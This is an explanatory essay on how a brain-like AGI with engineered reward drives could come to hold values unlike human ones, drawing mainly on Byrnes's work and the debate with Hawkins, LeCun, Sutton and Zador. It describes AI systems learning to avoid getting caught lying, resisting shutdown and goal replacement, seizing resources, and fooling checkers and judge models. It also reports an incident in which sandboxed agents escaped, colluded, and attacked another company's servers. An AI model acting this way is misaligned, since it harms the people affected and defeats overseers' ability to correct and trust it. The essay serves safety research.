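# Brain-like AGI with engineered drives: how its values could diverge from human values

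## What a brain-like AGI is and where its values would come from

A brain-like AGI is a hypothetical artificial general intelligence that would learn and plan by the same principles as the human brain, without being a copy of any person's brain. "General" means it could do the whole range of things people do with their minds, including long projects such as founding a company and running it for years without help. The most detailed account of how one might work, and of what could go wrong with it, is *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, a series of essays by Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training who studies AI safety at the Astera Institute. He revised the whole series in January 2026.

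On this view, all human desires trace back to a set of inborn reactions, such as disliking pain, liking food when hungry, and the reactions that make us care about friends. Learning builds everything else on top of them. In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* (2026), Byrnes points out that the source code of a brain-like AGI would have a slot for these reactions, and that programmers could put whatever they liked in it. With the wrong code there, the AI could understand people very well and still want things no person wants. This would be a value divergence, meaning a difference between what an AI comes to want and what people want that arises without anyone's malice. Researchers disagree about how exact the code would have to be to avoid one.

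### Two subsystems

In *Two subsystems* (2026), an essay in the series, Byrnes sorts the parts of the brain by whether their knowledge is built in from the start.

The learning subsystem comprises the cortex, the striatum (a region deep in the forebrain that helps to select actions), the cerebellum and related areas, which together make up more than 90% of the brain. Its learning rules and general wiring plan are innate, but its adjustable parameters, probably the strengths of connections between neurons, start at random values. Its early output is therefore useless, and may only make the newborn animal twitch. Over time, training signals adjust the parameters until the output helps the animal. The subsystem learns, among other things, a world model, a store of what things exist and what leads to what, which it uses to predict and plan.

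The steering subsystem consists mainly of the hypothalamus and the brainstem, and the genome specifies its circuits. Byrnes compares them to the fussy rules in tax software for which form to attach in which state. One rule covers which muscles to contract in order to vomit. Another responds to a shortage of food by producing hunger, reducing growth and fertility, and starting to reward the cortex for finding something to eat. Some of these circuits work without any learning. Mice seem to have a brainstem circuit that detects an expanding dark shape overhead, usually a bird, and connects directly to a circuit for running away. A mouse could not learn this response by trial and error because its first mistake would kill it.

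Other circuits in the steering subsystem send training signals to the learning subsystem, the most important of which is reward. A squirrel's cortex and a human's run broadly similar learning algorithms. In an example Byrnes admits is oversimplified, the squirrel ends up good at burying nuts and the human at winning status because their brainstems reward different things. Similarly, the same machine learning algorithm becomes strong at chess or at Go depending on the reward and data it receives.

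The genome cannot connect the mouse's escape circuit to the visual cortex, because the visual cortex learns its categories from scratch and the neurons that will represent a bird are not fixed in advance. The brainstem therefore has its own crude visual system, which is good enough for detecting birds but not for recognizing debt or a friend in trouble. To respond to those, an innate circuit has to connect to a learned concept that has no label and no fixed place in the learning subsystem, a problem known as symbol grounding.

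Byrnes gives several arguments that a wish for justice comes from the steering subsystem, as hunger does, and not from reason. First, MuZero, a Google DeepMind program that learns games by reward, would make random moves forever if its reward function always returned zero, and it would not start pursuing justice. Second, a cortex that only predicts its sensory inputs learns facts about what is, and (following Hume) no number of those facts can establish what ought to be. Third, researchers have found small groups of cells in the rodent hypothalamus that control parenting and sociability, much as they have found cells that control aggression. Only this third argument uses direct evidence from brains, and that evidence is from rodents. Byrnes expects the same of humans but has not shown it.

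### Actor, critic, model and reward

The arrangement resembles what AI researchers call actor-critic, model-based reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning is learning from the good or bad results of one's actions. For example, a child who touches a hot stove probably won't do it again. It is model-based if the learner also uses a model of the world to predict results, so that the child can avoid the stove just by thinking about what would happen. The actor proposes and carries out actions. The critic predicts how well a situation or plan will turn out, so the learner doesn't have to wait for the reward each time.

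In Byrnes's account, when someone thinks of going to the gym, the cortex, as actor and model, produces the thought, and the striatum, as critic, estimates how good it is from past experience. The steering subsystem then accepts the estimate or overrides it using its own information. For instance, if an animal is badly short of salt, the steering subsystem can rate a salty taste as good even though every earlier encounter trained the critic to predict an unpleasant one. A thought with a good final rating persists and starts to control the muscles, while one with a bad rating gives way to another, such as going to the café.

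The brain's learning method only loosely resembles existing algorithms. In textbook reinforcement learning, the reward depends on the state of the world and the action taken. Byrnes thinks that in a brain it also depends on what the animal is thinking about, and he calls the brain's method a variation on model-based reinforcement learning that nobody has invented yet. Today's reward-trained agents are therefore only related to brain-like AGI, and results from experiments on them may not fully carry over.

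### Drives are written, values are learned

The reward function is the rule that turns the present situation into a reward signal. Each of its components is an innate drive, also called a primary reward, such as the badness of pain. A learned value is something the mind comes to want or avoid after its drives have acted on its experience. The desire to get out of debt is learned, because no circuit in the brainstem detects debt.

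A little arithmetic makes the difference plain. Let V be the critic's estimate of how good it is to visit a particular café, and let r be the reward that a visit actually brings. After each visit the learner revises its estimate:

V ← V + 0.1(r − V)

The term in brackets is the surprise, which is the difference between the reward and the estimate. After each visit, the learner moves V a tenth of the way towards r. Suppose V starts at 0 and each visit brings a reward of 1. V is 0.1 after one visit, 0.19 after two, and 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.65, after ten. Then the cook leaves, and the next ten visits bring a reward of 0. Each of these visits reduces V by a tenth, so V ends at 0.65 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.23.

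The programmers wrote r and chose the learning rate of 0.1, but the learner computed V, including the values 0.65 and 0.23, from its experience. If the ten bad visits had come before the ten good ones, the same reward function and the same twenty rewards would have produced a final V of 0.65, almost three times as large. So two copies of one AI, with identical drives, could come to want different things because they experienced the same events in a different order.

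V is still 0.23 after ten visits without reward, so the learner goes on for a while valuing something its reward function has stopped rewarding. With enough further visits, though, V approaches r whatever r is, so a persistent error in r becomes a persistent error in V. Much of the disagreement about how exact the drives must be is over whether learning softens errors in the drives or passes them on, and this toy example shows both tendencies.

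A real critic would have to assess any thought the mind could form, including plans for situations it had never encountered, rather than store one number for one café. A programmer who disliked the result could in principle edit V directly, but would first have to find the right entries among millions of unlabelled ones while the system kept learning.

### Three groups of drives

What would go into the slot? *Two subsystems* distinguishes three groups of drives.

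Some drives are probably necessary for general intelligence, and curiosity is the best candidate. Programs that learned Atari games by reward made almost no progress in *Montezuma's Revenge* until researchers gave them something like curiosity. Byrnes suspects that an AI needs innate curiosity only early on, since a knowledgeable one would seek out information anyway as a means to its other ends. But curiosity doesn't determine what an AI learns about, so one with no other drive might spend its time finding ever deeper patterns in the shapes of clouds. Human newborns seem to have brainstem mechanisms that draw their attention to faces and speech, and an AGI may need a similar drive to attend to people and what they say. This drive would be easy to supply, because software can already tell speech from other sounds.

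The remaining human drives form another group, which includes hunger, disgust, awe, fear of spiders and the social drives. The social drives are innate, respond to other minds, and underlie compassion, guilt, pride, spite and the wish for approval. Byrnes argues that intelligence does not require them, and cites plainly intelligent people whose social drives differ greatly from the usual ones: high-functioning sociopaths, autistic people, people with schizophrenia, and a patient known as SM, who has no amygdala and more or less lacks negative social emotions. A sociopath can correctly answer questions about honour and fairness without feeling moved by either. These cases are good evidence that a mind can be intelligent without the typical social drives, but weaker evidence that it could be intelligent without any, since sociopaths, as Byrnes says, still find it more interesting to manipulate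 people than toys.

Lastly, there are drives that programmers invent. Someone who wanted an AI to make money would very likely write a reward function that increases with a bank balance, which is unlike anything in an animal's brainstem. Other programmers might reward better solar cells or correct predictions of share prices. A drive to do whatever a human supervisor wants would also belong here, but no one knows how to write it.

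Byrnes predicts that developers will, by default, combine the drives necessary for intelligence with invented ones and leave out the social drives. Nobody yet knows how the brain implements social drives, and a system can be impressive without them. The prediction could turn out wrong if researchers take an interest in social drives early enough. Jeff Hawkins, a neuroscience author who holds a similar two-part picture, is much less worried.

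### Three kinds of error

Programmers could get the drives wrong by leaving one out. An AI with no drive that makes another's suffering feel bad may still treat people well when that is useful, for example to win allies, but it will stop when treating them well is no longer useful.

Developers could also write a drive that responds to the wrong thing. The bank-balance drive, for example, responds to a number in an account. While the AI is weak, earning money may be the only way it can find to raise that number, so the drive will seem to work. A more capable AI could get the same reward by borrowing money or breaking into the bank's website.

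A drive could also have the wrong strength. Suppose a plan would win applause but injure a bystander. If applause earns a reward of 1 and the injury a penalty of 0.5, the plan scores +0.5 and the critic learns to favour it. If the penalty is 1.5, the plan scores −0.5 and the critic learns to disfavour it. Both drives respond to what they should in each case, and only the size of the penalty differs.

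### Where neuroscientists disagree

The most contested claim here is that the cortex learns from scratch. In his survey of opinion, Byrnes counts Hawkins, Dileep George and the computational neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly as broadly in favour. Most evolutionary psychologists, including Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker, disagree and think that evolution equipped the cortex with specialised modules. Joshua Tenenbaum's school of cognitive science also opposes the claim, as do those who liken evolution to the "pretraining" of a neural network, which would mean that the cortex begins life already competent at some things. If these critics are right, part of what makes human values human may lie in the cortex itself, and an engineer who copied only the drives would miss that part.

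Another objection is that the two-subsystem picture revives the triune brain, an idea that Paul MacLean and Carl Sagan popularised in the 1960s and 1970s. They described a reptilian brain, with a limbic system wrapped around it and a neocortex on top, each layer newer than the one beneath. This history is wrong, because the earliest vertebrates, half a billion years ago, already had precursors of all three layers. Byrnes agrees that the theory is rubbish and admits that his picture resembles it, but replies that his picture doesn't depend on that history. On his account, both subsystems are ancient and evolved together. Even in fruit flies, smells travel both to a structure that learns and to one with innate responses. The proportions changed, however. The telencephalon, which largely overlaps with the cortex and striatum, makes up 22% of a frog's brain, 51% of a chicken's and 87% of a human's.

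That answers the objection about evolution but leaves the one about innate modules open. If engineers build a learner with random starting parameters and attach a reward function to it, the two-part description is true of their machine, whether or not it is true of human brains. The biology still affects how well human experience predicts what values the machine would develop.

### Brain-like AGI and language models

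Byrnes guesses that a superintelligent brain-like AGI will arrive in 5 to 25 years, though he says it may come earlier or later. The strongest AI systems today are language models, such as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which tie on one general capability index and are three points apart on another (Zvi Mowshowitz, *AI #195*, 2026). In *How Friendly AI Will Become Deadly* (2026), a conversation with Liron Shapira, Byrnes called reinforcement learning, as a separate branch of AI, something of a forgotten backwater.

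Language models do get some reinforcement learning, but late in their training. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 5* repeats Yann LeCun's comparison of training to a cake, in which predicting internet text is the bulk, fine-tuning on examples is the icing, and reinforcement learning is the cherry, though perhaps an expensive one by now. A model that has learned to predict a person's next word can output that word, so it copies human behaviour directly, including its decency. Brains can't do this, because predicting what someone will say concerns sounds, while speaking requires commands to the larynx, and there is no mechanical way to turn one into the other. A brain-like AGI would therefore have its drives and whatever it learned under them, but no stock of human behaviour to start from.

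In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (February 2026), Byrnes claimed that language models will never figure things out far beyond human-made data as long as their abilities come mainly from imitation. Going further would require a new kind of AI, or language models rebuilt around pursuing goals. Byrnes expects either one to be ruthless by default, meaning it would pursue its desires by any effective means and wouldn't value honesty or others' welfare for their own sake.

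Mathematical work in the following months gives some reason to doubt the claim about limits. In the LessWrong forum thread *anaguma's Shortform*, the user anaguma relayed an account by Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University. Buckmaster said OpenAI researchers had told him that an internal model had proved that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up in finite time under smooth forcing. Such a proof would settle a Millennium Prize problem. Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had worked on the problem for a year with AI's help and released computer-checked proofs of related results.

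Language models have proved theorems that no human had proved, but Byrnes means something narrower by going "beyond human data". In the discussion under *LLMs are (still) mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL*, an essay of July 2026, Byrnes responded to AI results in mathematics from before the autumn. Byrnes argued that mathematicians can absorb such results within concepts they already have, whereas humanity spent some 200 years building number theory up to the Langlands programme, a web of conjectures linking distant parts of the subject. Byrnes proposes sealing millions of language models in a box for the equivalent of thousands of years to see whether they develop a science of their own. A single theorem, however famous, doesn't show whether they would. But a claim that only such an experiment could test is hard to check, and Byrnes concedes that it is tricky to turn the supposed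 limit into predictions about what future models will do.

Byrnes still holds this view. *My AGI safety research*, a review dated 4 December 2026, describes the learning algorithm of the cortex as "different from and more powerful than LLMs", just as the previous year's review did. Others also doubt that language models will be enough. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article from July 2026, reports that several leading researchers have left the big AI companies to try other designs, but notes that there is little hard evidence that scaling will stop working. If language models keep their lead, the question of engineered drives will matter for them only in the part of their training that uses reward, whereas every value of a brain-like AGI would depend on how that question is answered.

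## The view that a few simple drives are enough, and the case against it

Several well-known researchers agree that a learning machine needs something to make it pursue one goal rather than another, but they don't expect that part to be especially hard to write.

Jeff Hawkins, a co-founder of the brain-research company Numenta, holds the least worried version of this view. In his 2021 book *A Thousand Brains*, he argues that the neocortex, the largest part of the human cortex, learns a model of the world but, like a map, has no goals of its own. He attributes greed, aggression and the urge to dominate to older parts of the brain. He argues that engineers don't need to copy those parts, so intelligent machines won't have such motives unless somebody deliberately adds them.

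Hawkins thinks a machine would still need goals and some functions of the older brain, such as basic movements, but that its designers would choose them. He thinks a machine could ruin everyone by pursuing a badly chosen goal only if two improbable things both happened. It would have to ignore people's later requests after accepting the first one, and it would have to seize enough resources to defeat all their efforts to stop it.

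Yann LeCun, for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, wants programmers to write the drives by hand and make them permanent. His 2022 paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* describes an agent that imagines the results of different sequences of actions and picks the sequence with the lowest cost:

cost of a situation = intrinsic cost + predicted future intrinsic cost

The intrinsic cost is a reward function with the sign reversed, and a trainable critic predicts future intrinsic cost. Learning changes the critic but never the intrinsic cost, so the basic drives can't drift. The intrinsic cost is a weighted sum of separate terms, and another module can adjust the weights to suit the task. LeCun suggests terms that lower the cost when the agent has a full energy supply, meets something new, or perceives joy in nearby people. The last of these should produce empathy. In August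 2025 he said that a machine with this design could only pursue the objectives people gave it, within guardrails wired in by its designers. He named submission to humans and empathy as the two most important guardrails, alongside many simpler ones such as not running people over.

David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project at Google DeepMind, and Richard Sutton, co-author of the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, propose basing an AI's rewards on measurements of the world. In their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, they argue that an AI trained on human ratings can't get beyond what the raters already recognise as good, and that measurements such as exam results or heart rates don't impose this limit. If a user asked for help getting fitter, a neural network would turn the request into a reward based on heart rate, sleep and steps walked, and the user's later reactions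 would adjust the network. Silver and Sutton think this would make bad rewards correctable. If an AI that made paperclips began to worry people, they say, that worry would change the reward before the paperclips used up the Earth's resources. They add that perfect alignment isn't guaranteed, just as it isn't when people set goals for each other.

Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, starts from a recent accident, which he recounts in The Transmitter's *What AI can learn from hunger* (2026). About 1,200 OpenAI agents were taking a cybersecurity test in July, each supposedly sealed in its own environment, when they broke out and began to communicate. Roughly 700 of them joined an attack lasting several days on the servers of another company, Hugging Face. One agent wrote that they should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure, but dropped the objection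 when another urged it to keep going. Almost none of the agents tried to alert a human.

Zador thinks the agents knew they were breaking the rules and did not care. In his usage, a system knows that an action is harmful if something inside it represents that fact, and it cares if the fact changes what it does. Language models learn to be helpful and harmless in a final round of training, and the article compares the result to a veneer that people can easily strip away. Zador thinks biological brains offer something sturdier, because a small set of wants keeps lasting control over a much larger cognitive system.

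### What goes missing with the older brain

Hawkins and Byrnes both think the cortex gets its motives from elsewhere in the brain, and neither wants engineers to copy the lust for power. But Byrnes thinks compassion and guilt also come from the older parts of the brain, so an engineer who leaves those parts out loses these restraints along with the dangerous motives.

Engineers also can't leave out the drives, since an AGI without any would act at random, like MuZero without rewards. Hawkins's map analogy fairly describes a cortex without a steering subsystem, but nobody would sell or use that machine. Hawkins acknowledges this when he says that designers will add goals. He and Byrnes disagree about whether ordinary good sense is enough to choose them well.

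The easiest drives to write are those that reward a rise in an existing number, such as an account balance, because a programmer can do that in one line of code. Nobody can write such a line for compassion, because of the symbol grounding problem. So a developer in a hurry will write drives that leave other people out, even without deciding that other people don't matter.

### The bank-balance drive

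Suppose an AI has a single invented drive, which rewards it when a certain bank balance rises. It can earn $10,000 this month by honest work. It could also try to break into the bank's website and add $1,000,000 to the account, but if the attempt fails, the bank takes $20,000 in penalties. Let p be the chance that the break-in works. The expected gain from trying is then

1,000,000p − 20,000(1 − p)

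and this exceeds $10,000 once p is above about 0.03. If the AI would succeed one time in a hundred, it can expect to lose $9,800 by trying, so it does honest work. If it would succeed one time in twenty, it can expect to gain $31,000, so it breaks in.

The reward function and the desire are the same in both cases, and only the AI's skill has changed. Programmers who tested the weaker version would have seen months of honest work. They might well have concluded that the AI valued honest work, when it valued the number and had no better way to raise it. They could add a penalty for breaking into banks, but the AI might then borrow money it didn't intend to repay, or sell customers something worthless. Each new penalty covers a trick somebody has already thought of, and a more capable AI will think of others.

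An AI with this drive would also come to want things that its reward function doesn't mention. It can't raise the balance while it is switched off, so it has a reason to keep running. More computers would let it earn more. It also has a reason to stop its programmers from replacing the bank-balance drive, because an AI that no longer cared about the balance would do less to increase it. An AI that wanted only to prove theorems would have much the same reasons to keep running, gather computers and protect its goal. Researchers call this instrumental convergence, meaning that agents with very different desires tend to seek the same means. *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) credits the idea to Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom. Omohundro called these shared aims "basic AI drives", which is a little misleading here because the agent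 works them out for itself and they are not innate.

Zador and LeCun argued in a 2019 *Scientific American* article, *Don't Fear the Terminator*, that the urge to survive and dominate is a product of evolution, and that AI need not have it because AI didn't have to evolve. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, answered LeCun in a public exchange that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. A robot with the goal of bringing someone coffee has a reason to stay switched on even if it has no survival instinct. LeCun replied that nobody smart enough to build such a robot would give it such a simple objective without safeguards.

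Zador and LeCun seem right that a survival instinct won't appear by itself, and Russell seems right that a planner can have a reason to avoid being switched off without one. How strong that reason is depends on the task. The risk of being switched off hardly matters on a five-minute errand for coffee, but it matters a great deal for an AI that has to run a company for ten years.

A capable agent with a bank-balance drive has a motive for both of the events that Hawkins thought improbable, ignoring later requests and seizing resources, although a motive doesn't give it the ability. The correction in Silver and Sutton's plan works if people become worried in time and the AI lets their worry take effect. An AI that could foresee the correction, and that judged the future by its present desires, would have a reason to keep people from worrying until they could no longer correct it.

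### The argument that planners are ruthless by default

Money is only an example. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, where "ASI" stands for artificial superintelligence, Byrnes argues that nearly any objective would lead to the same trouble. One can set the argument out as five premises:

1. An AI that can build up a company over years, or invent a new science, must have some way of finding the rare actions that lead there.
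2. In practice there are only two ways. Either the AI imitates skilled people, or it has consequentialist desires, which are desires about how the future turns out, and searches for plans that fulfil them.
3. Imitation doesn't take an AI far beyond what people have already worked out.
4. A search for plans that fulfil desires will settle on the most effective means, honest or not, unless the desires themselves rule some means out.
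5. Nobody yet knows how to write drives that would reliably produce desires of that restraining kind.

If all five are true, an AI far more capable than people will be a ruthless agent until somebody invents the missing technique.

The demand for an explanation seems reasonable. A clod of dirt isn't ruthless, as Byrnes says, but neither dirt nor an AI that chose its actions at random would found a company.

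The claim that only imitation and planning can work is much weaker. One commenter on the essay asked for the argument behind it. Byrnes replied that conventional programming can also achieve impressive things, though he doesn't think it could reach superintelligence. He added that if another promising approach existed, lots of people would be working on it and he would have heard. This is a reason to think no other approach is popular, but it doesn't show that none is possible. The commenter suggested letting an AI think at great length and training it on the best results. Byrnes thought some mistakes would get through, the AI would become more confident in them and build on them, and over enough rounds it would get dumber.

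This dispute matters little for brain-like AGI, which by definition learns from reward and plans with a world model. It is a planner whatever other kinds of AI are possible. The limits of imitation don't matter either, since it has no stock of human behaviour to copy. Both premises serve to extend the argument to language models. The case against simple drives in a brain-like AGI depends on the claims about effective means and about what anyone knows how to write.

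Byrnes argues that planners favour any effective means, citing the experience of people who built reward-trained and planning agents before language models became dominant. They found these agents ruthless whenever they worked. Experiments with faulty rewards often support this. But the agents pursued simple objectives, such as points in a game. Their behaviour shows how planners act when their objectives don't include honesty, not that planning would make a mind that already valued honesty abandon it.

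Another commenter made this objection more precisely. A planner maximises its own estimate of how good a plan is, rather than anything in the world directly, and that estimate could in principle depend on learned concepts such as loyalty, prudence or keeping promises. For an agent that wanted to keep its promises, the most effective plan would be to keep them. This seems right, and it means that the argument for ruthlessness has to depend on the agent's drives rather than on planning. Planning makes an agent ruthless only if the agent doesn't care about honesty or other people.

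However, the same commenter warned that an agent that searches hard enough may find plans that its critic rates as very obedient but that are not obedient at all. The more plans the agent considers, the more its choice depends on the critic's mistakes. Suppose all the plans are equally good, and the critic's estimates contain random errors with a standard deviation of 1. If the agent picks the best-looking of 10 plans, the critic will have overrated that plan by about 1.5 on average. The average rises to about 3.2 with 1,000 plans and about 4.9 with a million.

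The commenter found some hope here. An agent misled by its own errors would also fail at ordinary work, so developers will have to fix that before they can sell it, and the fix might also make social goals more robust. If a plan for a bridge depends on a false belief about steel, the bridge falls down and the agent learns from the failure. However, a plan that only looks obedient to the agent's own critic still gets a high rating, and nothing corrects the error unless a person notices.

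### From "it is bad to lie" to "it is bad to get caught"

Byrnes calls algorithms of this kind "ruthless-ifiers", because they turn harmless-sounding objectives into alarming ones. Lying is the clearest case.

No program can reliably tell when a statement is a lie, so a programmer who wants an honest AI can't write a rule that penalizes lying itself. The programmer can instead penalize the AI when a checker, either a person or another program, catches a lie. Suppose a lie earns the AI a reward of 2, and getting caught subtracts 10. If the checker catches a fraction q of lies, a lie is worth 2 − 10q on average, while an honest answer is worth 0.

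At first the AI lies clumsily and the checker catches half of its lies. Each lie earns −3 on average, so the critic learns to rate lying as bad, and the training appears to have worked. Later the AI comes across a kind of lie that the checker catches only one time in twenty. This kind earns +1.5 on average, and the critic learns to favour it. The reward depended on getting caught, so the AI learned to avoid getting caught, without any malfunction. If the programmer raised the penalty to 100, lying would be rewarded on average only if the checker caught fewer than 2% of lies, instead of fewer than 20%. That would prevent many lies, but it would also make good concealment more valuable.

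Byrnes gives a similar example about happiness. "It's good if the human is happy" becomes a desire to maximise the probability that the human is happy, and forcibly drugging the human is one way to do that. LeCun's term for joy in nearby people has the same problem. If a module detects joy from faces and voices, a room of drugged, smiling people may lower the intrinsic cost as much as a room of people who are really happy. Making the module permanent doesn't prevent this, because the agent can change the people without changing the module. LeCun could add a guardrail against drugging people, and would surely want to, but nobody knows how to write a guardrail that makes the agent submit to humans, which would make most of the others unnecessary.

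One commenter thought honesty would usually be the better strategy, because chances to cheat safely may be rare and the punishment heavy. Someone who only pretended to care about friends, and exploited them when it seemed safe, would end up with few close friends, because people are good at reading each other. The commenter thought developers would find pretence even easier to detect, since they can see everything an AI does and rerun the same situation with small changes. The tools for checking AIs should also improve as AIs get better at deceiving.

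Byrnes replied that it isn't hard to keep two stories straight. People do it whenever they discuss a television character and then the actor. Lying does wear most people out, but he thinks the strain is emotional and that they feel it because they are not sociopaths. A capable AI could work out what its overseers would look for in each situation and act accordingly. Byrnes and the commenter could both be right, about AIs of different abilities. As long as the checker catches nearly everything, honesty is the better strategy, and an honest AI and a merely cautious one will behave the same way. The commenter has given a reason to hope that checkers will keep up, but no reason to expect this when an AI understands its checkers better than they understand it.

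The commenter also argued that our ancestors only needed to seem like good allies, yet evolution made most people truly care about their friends. Similar pressure on AI might have a similar result, whether or not anyone copied the human circuits. Byrnes replied by imagining a person whose only drive is to have as many grandchildren as possible, and who is clever enough to pursue it. This person could notice and copy anything an affectionate person does that leads to more grandchildren, so they should do at least as well. He suggests that evolution didn't produce such people because it can't build such an abstract drive into a brain, and because humans aren't good enough at long-term planning to benefit from it. He thinks neither obstacle would prevent an AI from scheming in this way.

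That reply is clever but speculative. Byrnes has a simpler one. Natural selection acted on the human reward function itself, so over many generations it could add a drive that made kindness feel good. AI developers normally write the reward function and then train the AI under it, and that training can't add a drive they left out. They could instead search many reward functions for one that produces kind AIs, but they would still need a way to tell kind AIs from AIs that only behave kindly when tested.

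### What humans and language models prove

Byrnes wrote the essay as a conversation with an imaginary optimist, who complains that he is ignoring the evidence that almost none of the people and language models anyone has met are ruthless sociopaths. Byrnes accepts this and explains that evolution gave humans social drives, and language models learned to imitate people who had them. A brain-like AGI with only the easy drives would have no social drives and nobody to imitate. The good behaviour of people and language models therefore doesn't count against his prediction, though it doesn't support it either. Byrnes concedes that there is no direct evidence about superintelligence yet either way.

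Humans show that a mind can learn from reward, plan years ahead and still be kind. Byrnes takes this as a strong hint that a workable design for AI exists, and he is looking for one. He says only that it "probably" exists, because human kindness may depend on more than the right drives. It might also require growing up in a human body, in a human community and at human speed, which no developer could easily arrange for an AI.

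Several commenters also argued to him that developers could start with a language model that already behaves decently, then add planning and long-term learning. One thought it more than 50% likely that training in good character, continued throughout the AI's later learning, would be enough to keep it nice, but was less sure about superintelligence. This commenter also pointed out that people interpret new experiences in light of their existing values, which often strengthens those values.

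Byrnes doubts that an AI would keep the values it absorbed from human writing. An AI that invents whole new fields needs some test of which ideas to keep, or its errors will pile up. That test amounts to an objective, and after enough learning it will influence the AI more than anything it learned from human writing. He argues that more character training won't prevent this, because such training relies on a pattern in human writing, where somebody who promises to be honest usually goes on to be honest. The further the AI drifts from human writing, the less it can draw on that pattern. The developers could keep an unchanged copy of the original model as a judge, but the AI would learn to fool it.

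Nobody has built a system that learns in this way, so both of them are guessing about a machine neither can describe in detail, but Byrnes has said which results would confuse him. He would definitely be confused if a company trained an AI by reward alone, from random starting parameters and with no human text, and it turned out not to be psychopathic. He would probably be confused if an AI was still not psychopathic after so much reward training that its written reasoning no longer resembled any language. The first result would be more informative here, because an AI trained from scratch on invented rewards is very close to a brain-like AGI with no social drives. If that AI turned out to be kind, it would be strong evidence that simple drives can be enough.

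In June 2026, Byrnes returned to the dispute between pessimists and language-model researchers in *Sympathy for both sides of the egregious misalignment debate*. He puts Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares on one side, who expect a scheming superintelligence that is not even slightly nice because nobody knows how to build any other kind. He puts almost everyone who works on language models on the other. Some of them also worry about scheming, but they would probably blame a race between companies, careless programmers or bad actors. Byrnes sympathizes with both camps but agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares about superintelligence itself. He says that anyone who thinks carefully about its properties will find good reasons to expect ruthlessness unless somebody makes a technical breakthrough. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025), who include Yudkowsky and Soares, likewise hold in *The Problem*,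 an introduction to the subject, that a superintelligence is very likely to be goal-directed and to pursue the wrong goals.

The two camps are mostly talking about different machines, so one can sympathise with both. In the February essay, Byrnes says that the pessimists' extra worry is about later systems that no longer get their abilities from imitation, rather than today's language models or slightly better ones. An optimist who is right about Claude could still be wrong about a brain-like AGI, and good behaviour from one is little evidence about the other.

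### What hunger controls

Zador's example works best against the weakness he started from, which is that good behaviour in language models is too easy to remove. An animal can't learn to stop needing food, however clever it becomes. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a review of how bodily states shape motivation, presents ample evidence that nerve signals about the body's internal state reach the dopamine system, which signals reward and predictions of reward, and that the animal's needs change how this system responds. Hunger also alters social behaviour and even parenting. It competes with thirst, pain and fear, so it doesn't always determine what an animal does. But The Transmitter's *Should I stay (and eat) or should I go?* opens with Hansel and Gretel, who are so hungry that they eat from the gingerbread house and ignore the danger.

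So a small innate circuit can keep influencing a large learning system for a lifetime, but whoever designs the circuit doesn't necessarily control what the system does. Evolution is the nearest thing to a designer here. It has no intentions, but hunger spread because it led animals to get enough nourishment. People now drink calorie-free sodas, which taste good but provide no nourishment. Rats will drink saccharin too, but it took chemists to make it. More recently, people have developed drugs such as semaglutide, which reduce hunger itself. The drive persisted throughout, but the learning system became capable enough to satisfy it without serving its function, and then to reduce it when it interfered with other desires.

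Unlike the bank-balance drive, hunger stops once it is satisfied. In the simplest models, the body has a target level for something it needs, and the reward for a meal is how much it narrows the gap between the current level and the target. If the target is 100 units of stored energy and the current level is 60, a 30-unit meal narrows the gap from 40 to 10 and brings a reward of 30. A second 30-unit meal would raise the level to 120 and widen the gap from 10 to 20. Its reward would be −10, so the animal stops eating after the first.

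Money might work like this as well. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* cites a proposal by Juechems and Summerfield that people set themselves financial goals, which act as target levels. An AI with a target of $1 million would gain nothing from stealing a second million, which is an improvement on an AI that wants as much as it can get. But until it reaches the target, it faces the same choice between work and theft. Afterwards, it has a reason to protect the money against every loss, and to protect itself, because it can't guard the money while it is switched off.

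Zador himself doesn't claim that the drives would be easy to write. In a podcast interview with The Transmitter (2024), he said that the usual way of giving an AI several objectives, multiplying each by a weight and adding them up, is brittle and not very effective. (LeCun's intrinsic cost is a sum of this kind, though its weights can shift with the task.) Animals handle competing objectives better. A hungry animal looks for food, but it will ignore its hunger and run if a predator is about to eat it. Zador said that some biological architecture lets evolution introduce new objectives that interact properly with the old ones, and that he doesn't think anyone knows how this works in biology or how to do it in a machine.

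In the same interview he said that the framework for trading objectives off against each other matters, not their content, which will undoubtedly differ between robots and people. He wanted a robot that washes the dishes, doesn't step on him, and does something sensible if the house catches fire. A good framework would help a robot balance these objectives. But not stepping on him is itself an objective, and no framework could have supplied it. An AI could trade off a bank balance, a share price and a supply of electricity as skilfully as an animal and still have no interest in anyone's welfare.

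Other proposals for built-in drives acknowledge this more openly. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) proposes grounding an AGI's goals in a small set of directives that the AI doesn't learn for itself. The AGI's safety then depends critically on which directives the designers choose, and the paper treats that choice as a central part of the alignment problem. *Artificial Id* (2026) proposes a separate internal drive that determines what an agent keeps pursuing, while another component does the reasoning. This design is safe only if the drive's signals correspond to outcomes that stay beneficial to the user, and the paper's experiment does not test the full system.

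By Zador's definition, a system cares about a fact if the fact changes what it does, so an AI with a bank-balance drive counts as caring even if it cares only about the balance. One OpenAI agent gave up its objection to harming Hugging Face because another agent urged it on. It would probably have held out if it had a drive against unauthorised harm that was as hard to override as hunger. But if it had an equally strong bank-balance drive instead, and the attack would make money, it would have joined in without being urged.

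## Copying human social drives: what the drives might respond to wrongly

Nobody knows how to write a drive against harming people, but most people seem to have one already. Byrnes therefore proposes that researchers work out how human social drives operate, edit them, and install the edited version in an AI. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), he argues that this could succeed because an AGI that resembles people closely enough can probably bring about a good future if people can. If people can't, he thinks the outlook is bad whatever anyone builds.

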